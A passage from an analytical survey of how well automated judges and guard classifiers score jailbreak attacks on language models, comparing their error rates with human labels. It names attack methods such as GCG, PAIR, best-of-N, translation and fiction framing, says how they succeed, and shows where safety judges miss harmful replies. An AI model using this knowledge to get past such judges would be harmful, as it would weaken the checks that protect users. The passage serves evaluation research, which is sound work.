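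The HarmBench classifier did much worse on a test set from *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024). The set contains 200 replies to jailbreak prompts, each labelled by three experts, who agreed about 95% of the time. It also includes 100 harmless examples from XSTest, a collection of innocent requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The classifier agreed with the labels on 78.3% of the 300 examples. It flagged 26.8% of the safe ones, and many of these false positives came from XSTest. Gao's figures imply a false positive rate of about 16% on HarmBench's own validation set.

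Two other sets gave results in between. For *JADES* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025), three annotators labeled 400 replies as failed, partially successful or successful jailbreaks. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa that works for several annotators and ordered labels, was 0.823. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* reports that the HarmBench classifier agreed with people on 88.3% of these replies if partial successes count as unsafe.

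In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) labelled 500 outputs themselves, and the classifier agreed with them on 84%. They chose many of the outputs from experiments where the automatic labels looked doubtful, so their sample was harder than usual.

The classifier's best result came from the set its own developers built. A researcher who cites that result for a new study assumes that the new replies resemble the ones in that set, including in the share that are harmless but sound dangerous.

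Accuracy can also be high because one label is rare. JailMeter-Eva, a set of 330 replies with all refusals removed, contains only 73 successful jailbreaks, so a judge that called everything a failure would score 77.9%. JailbreakBench's prompted judge scored 85.5% on it, but its precision was 64.7%, so more than a third of the successes it reported were failures. On JailbreakBench's own set, 190 of the 300 examples are safe, so a judge that labeled everything safe would score 63.3%. The keyword rule that Chao and colleagues tested scored lower than that, at 56.0%.

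### Prompted judges and guard models

Prompted judges have produced some of the best and worst results. On the JailbreakBench set, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B agreed with the labels more than 90% of the time, compared with 87.7% for Llama Guard 2 and 72.0% for the original Llama Guard. Gao tested three much smaller chat models on HarmBench's validation set, where people had labelled about 45% of the replies unsafe. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures.

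| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Replies reported unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 90.1% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 77.2% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 94.0% | 17.4% | 62.1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 88.9% | 5.9% | 57.1% | 3% |

Depending on the judge, 53% or 3% of the same 596 replies therefore appear unsafe. The Qwen models were usually right when they flagged a reply, but they missed most of the harmful ones. Gao concludes that researchers should prefer a dedicated classifier to a prompted judge. The evidence supports this for small models given one short, untuned prompt, but we can infer little from it about GPT-4 or newer models. The classifier also had the advantage of being tested on the kind of data it was built for.

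A judge's instructions make a large difference to its agreement with humans, even when the underlying model stays the same. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* ran five prompted methods on a single 27-billion-parameter model, modified to remove refusals so that it would grade harmful text. On the 400 replies from Chu and colleagues, their own method, JADES, did best, with 92.3% agreement and a false positive rate of 5.8%. StrongREJECT came second, with 89.5% agreement. The JailbreakBench prompt, which asks for a single overall verdict, had the lowest F1, at 81.2%, compared with 92.5% for JADES.

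JADES splits a harmful request into at most five weighted sub-questions. It removes irrelevant sentences from the reply, matches the rest to the sub-questions, scores each answer from 0 to 1, and takes the weighted average. A vague reply to the request about the neighbour's dog would lose points for naming no poison and no dose, despite its cooperative tone. Chu and colleagues reported 98.5% agreement on the same 400 replies, six points higher than in the later test. The later test used a different underlying model, which may explain the drop. But Chu and colleagues built both the method and the test set, so both probably reflect the same definition of success. JADES also did well on JailMeter-Eva, a set that came from a competing method, with 95.2%.

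### The RoBERTa judge

GPTFuzz is a tool that generates jailbreak prompts by mutating existing ones. Its developers released the RoBERTa classifier trained on 6,160 labelled replies, and other researchers have since used it as a judge. Ran and colleagues compared it with about twenty other judges on 4,000 human-labelled replies from Safe-RLHF and 1,000 from JAILJUDGE. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, recall and precision, in percent.

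| Judge | Safe-RLHF | JAILJUDGE |
|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz's RoBERTa | 71 / 57 / 88 | 82 / 59 / 78 |
| BeaverTails classifier (7 billion parameters) | 89 / 87 / 93 | 82 / 58 / 81 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71 / 52 / 96 | 82 / 81 / 67 |
| Prompted OpenAI chat model | 79 / 69 / 93 | 90 / 75 / 92 |
| Keyword rule | 59 / 99 / 58 | 72 / 94 / 53 |
| Perspective, toxicity score | 51 / 19 / 80 | 68 / 3 / 56 |

GPTFuzz's classifier did about as well as Llama Guard 3, a model more than twenty times its size, but it missed about two in five unsafe replies on both sets. The keyword rule caught nearly all the unsafe replies, but almost half of the replies it flagged were safe. Perspective missed 97% of the unsafe replies in JAILJUDGE, as expected of a toxicity scorer given polite but harmful advice. About 31% of that set is unsafe, so Perspective's 68% accuracy is no better than it would be if it labeled every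 reply safe.

A classifier can do much better on a familiar test set. The BeaverTails classifier's recall was 87% on Safe-RLHF, which the same research group made, but 58% on JAILJUDGE, about the same as GPTFuzz's recall there.

Luo and Han tested a different fine-tuned RoBERTa judge, from Xu and colleagues, on their 500 outputs. It agreed with Luo and Han on 72%. Its kappa was 0.38 on outputs from undefended models and 0.49 on outputs from models with added defences, compared with 0.64 and 0.80 for the HarmBench classifier. *Characterizing and Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs against Jailbreak Attacks* (2024) compared six judges on 100 replies and also found that the HarmBench classifier agreed best with people, ahead of fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models. RoBERTa judges are evidently usable as a first filter that takes little compute, but they miss too much harm for a benchmark that depends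 on finding most of it.

### Grading how much a reply helps

A yes-or-no label treats a useless answer and a complete set of instructions alike if neither is a refusal. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this has made many jailbreaks look far more effective than they are. Translating requests into Scots Gaelic, for example, had a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this result, the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent, and the bomb-making answer they gave as an example contained no usable information.

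Their judge, StrongREJECT, prompts a chat model to decide whether the reply refuses and to rate from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. It rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and computes

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Suppose the chatbot answers the request about the dog with "Sure, just put some poison where it will find it." With ratings of 2 for specific and 3 for convincing, which become 0.25 and 0.5, the score is 0.375. A plain refusal gets 0, and so does cheerful nonsense. They also fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model to imitate these scores, for researchers who want to run the judge on their own machine.

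To test their StrongREJECT judge, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 replies from 1 to 5, and took the median rating for each reply. The replies came from four models, 17 jailbreaks and 60 requests. On a 0-to-1 scale, a keyword rule scored replies 0.48 higher than people did on average. A GPT-4 judge from earlier work was 0.21 too high, and OpenAI's moderation service, which detects harmful content rather than compliance, was 0.16 too low. StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier were both within 0.03. Souly and colleagues designed the test around usefulness to an attacker, which favours StrongREJECT because it was built to measure usefulness. The HarmBench classifier came about as close without that advantage.

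### From error rates to a reported rate

A benchmark reports the share of outputs that the judge flags, which can be far from the share that are truly unsafe. Let p be the true unsafe rate among N outputs. Of the pN unsafe outputs, the judge flags a fraction 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false negative rate. Of the (1 − p)N safe ones, it wrongly flags a fraction FPR, the false positive rate. Adding the two groups and dividing by N gives the expected reported rate q:

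q = (1 − FNR)p + FPR(1 − p)

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four judges on 100 examples from the JailbreakBench set, half of them unsafe. The HarmBench classifier had a false negative rate of 0.12 and a false positive rate of 0.22. Suppose it judges 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are unsafe. At those error rates, it would flag 44 of the 50 unsafe outputs and 209 of the 950 safe ones. The reported unsafe rate would be 25.3%, compared with a true rate of 5%, and only 17% of the flagged outputs would be unsafe.

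The table repeats the calculation for all four judges.

| Judge | FNR | FPR | Reported rate if 5% are unsafe | Reported rate if 50% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.12 | 0.22 | 25.3% | 55% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.10 | 12.0% | 30% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 16.2% | 54% |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.12 | 16.3% | 55% |

At a true rate of 5%, false positives make up most of every classifier's reported rate. WildGuard misses almost no harmful outputs, but its reported rate is more than three times the true rate. ShieldGemma misses half of the harmful outputs, yet its reported rate is the closest to the true rate because its misses partly offset its false positives. At a true rate of 50%, its reported rate is by far the least accurate of the four.

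The formula can be rearranged as q = FPR + (1 − FNR − FPR)p, so the reported rate q is a linear function of the true rate p. A model that never produces anything unsafe would still get a reported rate equal to the FPR, which is 22% for the HarmBench classifier in this example. The slope is 0.66, so real improvements look smaller than they are. If a developer cut the true rate from 5% to 1%, the reported rate would fall only from 25.3% to 22.7%. The two rates are equal only at p = FPR / (FPR + FNR), or about 65% here, and the reported rate is too high below that point and too low above it.

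These numbers are imprecise. The FPR of 0.22 comes from 11 errors on 50 safe examples, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.13 to 0.35. At a true rate of 5%, the reported rate could be from about 17% to 38%, before counting uncertainty about the FNR. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard differ by only one reply in how many harmful replies they missed.

The safe examples are also unusually hard, because about half of the safe replies in the full JailbreakBench set come from XSTest. The classifier would probably flag ordinary chat less often. Changes in writing style alone can also shift its error rates, as Eiras and colleagues found. The 25.3% figure therefore shows how much such a false positive rate would distort a reported rate, and isn't a forecast for any particular benchmark.

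Some recent judges make the opposite trade, accepting more false negatives in return for fewer false positives. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measured an FNR of 23.6% and an FPR of 2.3% on 600 human-labelled replies from current frontier models. With those error rates, a true rate of 5% would be reported as 6.0%, and a true rate of 50% as 39%.

### When two judges rank the same models differently

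A judge that inflates failure rates can still rank models correctly if its false positive and false negative rates are the same for every model and add up to less than 1, because a higher true rate then always produces a higher expected reported rate. Two such judges would report different rates but rank the models in the same order, apart from chance. In a small test, chance can change the order. A model that fails on 13 of 100 requests has a 95% interval of about 8% to 21%, so the order of many neighbouring models in a ranking is close to arbitrary.

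A systematic reversal requires error rates that differ between models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which models A and B both produce unsafe replies at a true rate of 50%, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the replies from each, but it reports rates of 46% for A and 60% for B. This happens if, for instance, the judge catches 76% of A's unsafe replies and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, but catches 90% of B's unsafe replies and wrongly flags 30% of its safe ones. The judge's overall accuracy is the same for both models, so it does not reveal this difference in error rates.

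Now suppose that A is worse than B, with a true rate of 55%. The same judge reports 49% for A and still 60% for B, so it ranks the less safe model as safer. A different judge, whose error rates on both models matched the first judge's error rates on B, would report 63% for A and 60% for B, which is the correct order. Two judges can therefore rank the same models in opposite orders without either being especially bad.

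Real judges do have such uneven errors. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which both a rule-based judge and GPT-4 often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harm, an error that was rare on other models. They also cite evidence that measured success rates fall as replies get longer, possibly because the judge's accuracy varies with length.

The clearest reversals in the data from Souly and colleagues are in the rankings of attacks rather than models. The researchers ranked jailbreaks against GPT-3.5 Turbo by human ratings of their success and by each judge's scores, then compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

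| Judge | Correlation with people's ranking |
|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | 0.90 |
| StrongREJECT, prompted | 0.85 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.82 |
| Judge from the PAIR attack | 0.25 |
| Earlier GPT-4 judge | 0.16 |
| OpenAI moderation service | −0.10 |
| Keyword rule | −0.39 |

The keyword rule tended to rank the least useful attacks near the top. Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks which are good at preventing refusals also make the model less capable. They checked this with Dolphin, a model trained without safety restrictions, which answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers, as well as GPT-4o's score on 171 harmless exam questions. An attack that turns requests into an unusual encoding, for example, may get many replies that contain neither a refusal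 nor any help. The keyword rule counts each of these as a success, so its false positive rate rises as attacks get better at preventing refusals.

### Thresholds

A classifier's error rates depend on the threshold chosen for it. For example, if a classifier has an AUROC of 0.91 and its scores for safe and unsafe outputs follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1% of safe outputs would catch 33% of unsafe ones. Flagging 5% of safe outputs would catch 60%, and flagging 20% would catch 85%. If 5% of all outputs are unsafe, the reported unsafe rates at these three thresholds would be 2.6%, 7.7% and 23.3%. Readers who are given the AUROC and the reported rate therefore also need the threshold to interpret that rate.

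For graded judges, the threshold also determines what counts as harm. In JADES, a score of 0.25 or less means failure, and 0.75 or more means full success. Counting every score above 0.25 as a success, Chu and colleagues put one attack's success rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo at 69%, where earlier work had reported 93%. But full successes made up at most a quarter of all successes for every attack they tested, so counting only those would lower this attack's rate to about 17% or less. The right threshold depends on whether partial instructions are dangerous. They may well be when the question is about poisons, but half a program may be of little use to someone who asked for working malware.

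Agreement with people also falls when a judge has to sort replies into three categories instead of two. In its developers' own test, JADES matched the human labels on 98.5% of replies with two categories and 86.3% with three.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated when its scores match the share of outputs that are unsafe, so about 80% of the outputs it scores 0.8 should be unsafe. To check this, a researcher groups human-labelled outputs by score and compares each group's average score with the share that people called unsafe. If 200 outputs average 0.8 and people call 110 of them (55%) unsafe, the classifier is overconfident by 25 percentage points in that range. The expected calibration error is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of outputs in each group.

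AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a high AUROC is no evidence of calibration. Squaring every score would turn 0.8 into 0.64 but leave the AUROC unchanged. Similarly, the probability that Gao computes from a judge's "Yes" and "No" answers always lies between 0 and 1, but that doesn't guarantee that a value of 0.9 is correct nine times in ten.

Calibration also depends on how common unsafe outputs are. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a test set that is half unsafe. A score of 0.8 is then four times as common among unsafe outputs as among safe ones. If only 5% of outputs are unsafe and nothing else changes, there are 19 safe outputs for every unsafe one. The odds that an output scoring 0.8 is unsafe become 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. An output would need a score of 0.95 to be as likely to be unsafe as safe.

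### When the classifier changes

The meaning of a score can also change over time, as it has with Perspective. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, studied RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers give to language models to see how toxic the continuations are. Its makers had scored the openings with Perspective by September 2020. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them in February 2023, after Jigsaw had retrained the model.

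The number of openings with a toxicity score above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49% drop, though these counts give 46%. Only 232 openings changed from non-toxic to toxic. The average score fell from 0.29 to 0.19. Since a calibrated classifier's average score on a collection equals the share that is truly toxic, the two versions can't both have been calibrated for the same definition of toxicity. The new version may have been better, since Jigsaw retrains the model partly to remove biases. Even so, a researcher who compared new scores with old ones would unknowingly have been using two different judges.

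HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford, gave 37 language models the same 1,000 prompts, collected five continuations of each, and published the share that Perspective labelled toxic. HELM's developers scored each model's text around the time they added the model, so older and newer entries were scored by different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the text in April 2023. The toxic share changed for 13 models, which produced 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, although its toxic share fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. The models' toxic shares were so close that a small correction could move one model past a dozen others. The least toxic models hardly changed rank.

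Published research on reducing toxicity had the same weakness. One method, UDDIA, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%, which is the highest score among 25 continuations of each opening, averaged across openings. A few months later, the same text scored 23.6% on a newer version of Perspective. A competing team that scored its own method with the newer version and copied UDDIA's published figure could have claimed a 9.6-point improvement for text that was no less toxic.

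### Whether attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. They treat a success rate as an estimate, like the survival rate in a medical trial, and set two conditions for comparing estimates. The underlying quantities have to be comparable (conceptual coherence), and each estimate has to measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another fails the first condition, even if doctors measure both rates accurately.

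This kind of comparison is common in jailbreak research. In one well-known paper, a method that varies the model's sampling settings succeeded on 89% of requests, and GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to the prompt, succeeded on 31%. The 89% came from collecting 392 replies per request and judging only the one that looked most harmful, whereas the GCG figure came from judging a single reply per request. The number of attempts could explain most of the gap. If a request has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful reply on each attempt, the chance of at least one in 392 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%.

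Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repeated sampling alone would produce a success. They sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 supposedly harmful requests from a comparison of 17 jailbreaks, without using a jailbreak, and drew 50 replies per request at a high temperature, which makes the output more random. Their judge found at least one success for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point difference means little, but most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60%.

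Some of the requests weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one of the ten requests in the political activities category a clear violation of OpenAI's policy if answered, seven borderline and two acceptable. Even a judge that detected compliance perfectly would overstate the danger on such a set, because it would count helpful answers to acceptable requests as successful attacks.

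Comparing models or attacks with the same judge is also unfair if the judge's error rates differ between them, and few studies of jailbreaks check whether they do. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack.

Their argument applies to rates, not to other uses of jailbreak tests. If a person reads a reply and confirms that it contains working instructions for a weapon, the model can produce such instructions, whatever the judge's error rates are. The errors that studies have measured for the better judges are also too small to explain a very large gap, such as one model being flagged on 5% of requests and another on 90% with equal numbers of attempts. Comparisons between systems that differ by a few points are most at risk from judge errors, and these include many of the claims that a new attack or defence beats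 the previous best.

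## Accuracy on outputs from attacked and unfamiliar models

Developers test a judge on a limited range of text, and its error rates can change when it grades other kinds. Researchers call this change in the kind of text distribution shift. A new jailbreak test may involve a newer model, a new attack, and requests about harms that the judge's test set left out. In that case, 90% accuracy on the test set is weak evidence of how accurately the judge will grade the new replies.

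### Unfamiliar models, attacks and harms

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) sorts these shifts by whether they come from the model, the attack or the subject.

Model shift means the replies come from a model with a different style. For example, a very small model asked how to poison the neighbour's dog might answer "I cannot help. First, choose a soft meat" and then give a recipe. A judge tested on fluent replies that plainly refuse or plainly comply could label this reply either safe or harmful. When Schwinn and colleagues sent requests without a jailbreak, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of the replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from Gemma 3 27B. Half the replies in each sample were harmful, so guessing would score 50%.

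Attack shift occurs when an attack changes the form of a model's reply. For example, a model asked for a short story about a man who poisons a dog may give a working method in the dialogue. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) compared several prompted judges on the same set of replies to attacks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the reference. Gemini labelled 41 of the replies to fictional prompts as complying with the harmful request. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B recognised none of these, while gpt-oss-20b recognised 37. Across all the attacks, the small judges usually labelled compliant replies "evasive". The instructions made this mistake more likely by describing evasion partly as deflecting into fiction. Qwen3 8B, another small judge, recognised 21 of 30 compliant replies when the attack showed the model examples of compliance, but only 95 of 280 across all attacks.

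Data shift is a change in subject. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that subtle propaganda is harder to recognise than explicit violence, and local crimes may be harder still. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026) searched twelve English safety datasets, 80,587 prompts in all, for 20 terms connected with crime in Bangladesh, such as *yaba* (methamphetamine pills) and *hundi* (an informal money-transfer network). They found one match, for "dowry".

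Islam and colleagues then collected replies from 18 models to prompts about such crimes, in Bengali and English, and compared guard models with a prompted judge that they had checked against human judgments. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard had a kappa of 0.667 with that judge, while Llama Guard 4 had 0.014, about chance level. They attribute Llama Guard's low agreement to a difference in thresholds, since it flagged about 15% of replies and the judge called 54% at least partly harmful. But if Llama Guard had flagged only replies that the judge also considered unsafe, kappa would have been about 0.27. It must often have flagged replies that the judge considered safe, so a difference in thresholds can't be the whole explanation. Unfamiliar subjects may also have contributed, though the study doesn't isolate their effect on the guard models.

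### The coin-flip study

To measure how these shifts act together, Schwinn and colleagues drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench's 400 and sent them to four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen3 32B. They used five methods, including asking directly.

| Method | How it works | Use of a judge during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Sends the request unchanged and samples several replies | None |
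| GCG | Searches for a suffix that makes a compliant opening more likely | None |
| GCG-REINFORCE | Runs a similar search for replies that a judge calls harmful | Supplies the reward |
| Best-of-N | Makes random changes to characters, up to 10,000 times per request | Picks the most harmful-looking reply |
| PAIR | Has a second language model rewrite the prompt repeatedly | Gives feedback on each attempt |

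StrongREJECT's fine-tuned version scored all the replies from 0 to 1, and people labelled only those that scored above 0.5. Of the 6,642 labelled replies, the researchers labelled 2,370, and workers from Labelbox, a labelling company, labelled the rest after passing a quiz of ten examples. The labels ran from 1 for an explicit refusal to 5 for full compliance, and 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers checked 90 of the Labelbox labels and agreed with 95% of them about whether the reply was harmful.

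People judged 1,437 of the replies harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 78% of the labelled replies were false positives for StrongREJECT. The paper reverses the percentages, reporting 78% harmful and 22% harmless.

The researchers then tested four other judges, which were the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, NVIDIA's Aegis-Guard, and JailJudge, a dedicated jailbreak judge. They reduced the sample to 2,746 replies, half of them harmful for each pairing of model and attack. The judges averaged 57% accuracy, or 53% according to another passage in the paper. Replies from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge, but the difficulty of judging replies to each attack varied by model. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's replies to direct requests were some of the hardest to judge, while Gemma 3 27B's were considerably easier.

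Changing the threshold wouldn't have helped much. On replies from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 (slightly worse than chance) for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG. Averaging the scores of several judges didn't produce a clear correlation with the human ratings either.

### Attack success after correction for precision

Most studies count an attack as successful if the judge flags any reply to the request. Schwinn and colleagues corrected the resulting success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. If an attack has a reported success rate of 90% and the judge's precision is 22%, the corrected rate is about 20%. In the comparison they highlight, best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest afterwards.

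The direction of this result is more trustworthy than the size of the drop. The correction removes false positives but can't add harmful replies that StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the replies it passed. The correction also treats each success as resting on one flagged reply. A request with ten flagged replies is more likely to have drawn at least one harmful reply than a request with only one, so the researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies per request before declaring success.

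The researchers also tracked replies throughout each attack, expecting that a longer search might produce more harmful text. The human ratings stayed mostly flat. The researchers acknowledge that this may be partly because StrongREJECT had already filtered out most refusals from the early stages.

### When all the judges agree

A common remedy for an unreliable judge is to use several. To test this, Schwinn and colleagues defined a concordance score. If p is the share of judges that call a reply harmful, the score is

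S = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where 0 log₂ 0 counts as 0. With four judges, S is 1 if all of them agree, 0.19 if one dissents and 0 if they split evenly. The researchers averaged the score over the replies to each request and compared it with the judges' accuracy. They found no clear relationship. On several requests, the judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong.

Their JudgeStressTest dataset gives more evidence that judges make the same mistakes, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the judges make. The dataset contains 971 replies that at most one of the four judges labelled correctly. To check that these replies are hard for judges in general, the researchers held out one judge at a time and looked at the replies that the other three all got wrong. If errors were independent, the held-out judge would do about as well on those replies as elsewhere. Instead,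 three of the judges, with overall accuracies between 51% and 59%, were right on only 17% to 30% of these replies.

The other dataset, ReliableBench, keeps the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate, with an average accuracy of 70%. If each request counts equally and the overall average was 57%, the remaining 59 averaged about 48%. Some requests are probably easier to judge, but part of this gap must be luck, because the researchers chose the 41 using the judges' accuracy on the same labelled replies, and the balanced sample has only about 27 replies per request. ReliableBench also covers a narrower set of requests than HarmBench, so a model could be safe on its easily judged requests and unsafe on the rest.

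### What the coin flip applies to

Schwinn and colleagues conclude that judges in adversarial tests do, on average, only slightly better than a coin flip. This is true of their sample, which is much harder to judge than the full set of replies to an attack. StrongREJECT had judged the easy refusals harmless, so nobody labelled them and they didn't count towards the other judges' accuracy.

This effect can be large. For example, a judge that catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would have an accuracy of 92.5% on a random sample of replies, half of them harmful. Suppose the harmless half were replaced with harmless replies that StrongREJECT has flagged. If the same judge tends to make the same mistakes as StrongREJECT, it might flag 80% of these, and its accuracy would drop to 55%. AUROC would drop too because, although it doesn't depend on the proportion of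 harmful replies, it depends on which harmless replies they are compared with.

StrongREJECT's poor precision is partly due to how rare harmful replies are. If 3 in 1,000 attempts produce a harmful reply, a judge that catches 90% of harmful replies and flags only 1% of harmless ones has a precision of about 21%. Best-of-N used up to 10,000 attempts per request, so its harmful replies may well have been that rare.

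The labels depend more on whether the model tried to comply than on whether its content was accurate. Malicious code that wouldn't run could still count as harmful, so a judge that looks for usable instructions would sometimes be marked wrong for a defensible verdict. But this can't explain most of StrongREJECT's false positives, because the rule should make people call *more* replies harmful, and they still called 78% harmless. The boundary between harmless and harmful is also vague. The scale puts a reply with "incomplete information" at level 2, which is harmless, and one with "incomplete instructions" at level 3, which is harmful.

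All four judges date from 2024 or earlier, and the study didn't include a frontier chat model as a judge. Its results support a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. Once StrongREJECT has flagged a reply to an attack, checking that reply with one of these four judges adds little information. This is still a serious problem for jailbreak research, because the reported success rate is based on the flagged replies.

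### Why other samples gave better results

Studies that drew their samples differently have found much better agreement. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 with harmful requests in English and Hausa. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with human experts on 234 of 270 randomly sampled replies (86.7%). Of the replies it flagged, 94.4% were unsafe.

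That precision depends on a sample in which about 72% of the replies were unsafe. Said and Sani report a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%, but these are shares of all 270 replies. The judge wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe replies and missed about 13% of the unsafe ones. With those error rates, precision would fall from 94% to about 26% if 5% of replies were unsafe. StrongREJECT's 22% in the coin-flip study therefore doesn't necessarily mean the judge was unusually bad.

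Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of sample affects a single judge's measured accuracy. In *MUSE*, a platform for testing models in multi-turn conversations, they compared GPT-5.2's verdicts with human labels on 140 replies, chosen to include many cases of full and partial compliance. The judge's label matched the human label on a five-level scale 66% of the time. If only full compliance counts as harmful, its accuracy on the sample works out at about 84%. Reweighting the sample to match how often the judge gave each label in the whole experiment raised this to 98%. Precision stayed at 58%, so about four in ten of the replies that the judge labelled as full compliance were not full compliance according to the human labels.

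The same study compared GPT-5.2 with WildGuard. When partial compliance counted as harmful, the two agreed on 97.3% of replies to direct requests and 77.9% of replies from multi-turn attacks. Most of this drop came from having fewer easy refusals, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, barely changed, from 0.56 to 0.53. When only full compliance counted, kappa fell from 0.65 to 0.28. WildGuard also flags partial compliance, which was common in the multi-turn sample, so the difference between the two judges' criteria affected more replies there.

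Borderline replies are hard to judge in other samples too. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B judge replies from 21 models. The judges' estimates of how often models refuse harmless requests correlated at 0.990, but their estimates of harmful compliance correlated at only 0.356. They disagreed mostly about replies with disclaimers, indirect help or a safety warning before the answer. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters examined 240 replies, chosen to include many that judges disagreed on, and called 108 ambiguous or partial. On the other 132, GPT-4o agreed with the raters 78% of the time and Llama Guard 77%.

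Some checks compare only how many replies people and a classifier call unsafe, not whether they agree on each reply. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people called 136 of 300 replies unsafe and GPT-4o called 150 unsafe. They must have disagreed on at least 14 replies and could have disagreed on many more, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

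A judge that misses every compliant reply can also look accurate if most of the sample is refusals. In one of Bin Safi's tests, Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the reference judge on 78% of 900 replies from Gemma 3 12B. It labelled none of them compliant, while the reference judge labelled 128 compliant, so an attack success rate based on its labels would have been zero. Refusals made up 72% of the set, so recognising them was enough for a respectable agreement score.

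The study that found near-chance accuracy is mostly compatible with the more favourable ones. Judges are good at recognising plain refusals but much worse at telling real help from text that resembles it, so their measured accuracy depends on how many replies of each kind a study includes.

### Agreement by target model

The mix of replies doesn't explain everything. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) sent 400 harmful requests to each of twelve models, first plainly and then inside published jailbreak templates. A classifier in the style of JailbreakBench's judge labelled the replies, and one person rechecked about 80 per model. The table shows six of the models, and both percentages are for requests inside jailbreak templates. "Unclear" replies are neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance.

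| Target model | Attack success | Unclear replies | Kappa with the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 70.8% | 31.1% | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 65.6% | 24.7% | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.2% | 12.3% | 0.83 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 25.4% | 9.2% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.4% | 2.1% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0.91 |

Across all twelve models, kappa fell as attack success rose (r = −0.96). If the classifier's error rates had been the same for every model, kappa should have been lowest for the safest models, because chance agreement is very high when harm is rare. The classifier must therefore have made more errors on the vulnerable models. If the rechecked replies had the same mix of harmful and harmless replies as the rest, the kappas imply about 11 disagreements in 80 for Qwen2.5 0.5B and about one in 80 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safe model's kappa can thus depend on a single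 reply, but the difference of about ten disagreements between these two models is harder to attribute to chance.

The likely cause is the incoherent text that small models produce under attack. Pal can't separate the effect of this text from other differences between the models, since the small ones also ran in compressed form on local hardware and the large ones ran on hosted services. Labels from one person are also a weak reference for replies that are hard to classify.

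The classifier's confidence was a poor indicator of its reliability. Its average confidence on a model's replies correlated only weakly with kappa (r = 0.31), and with twelve models that correlation could easily be chance. In Said and Sani's study, the judge's average confidence was 0.99, but it disagreed with the experts on 36 of 270 replies.

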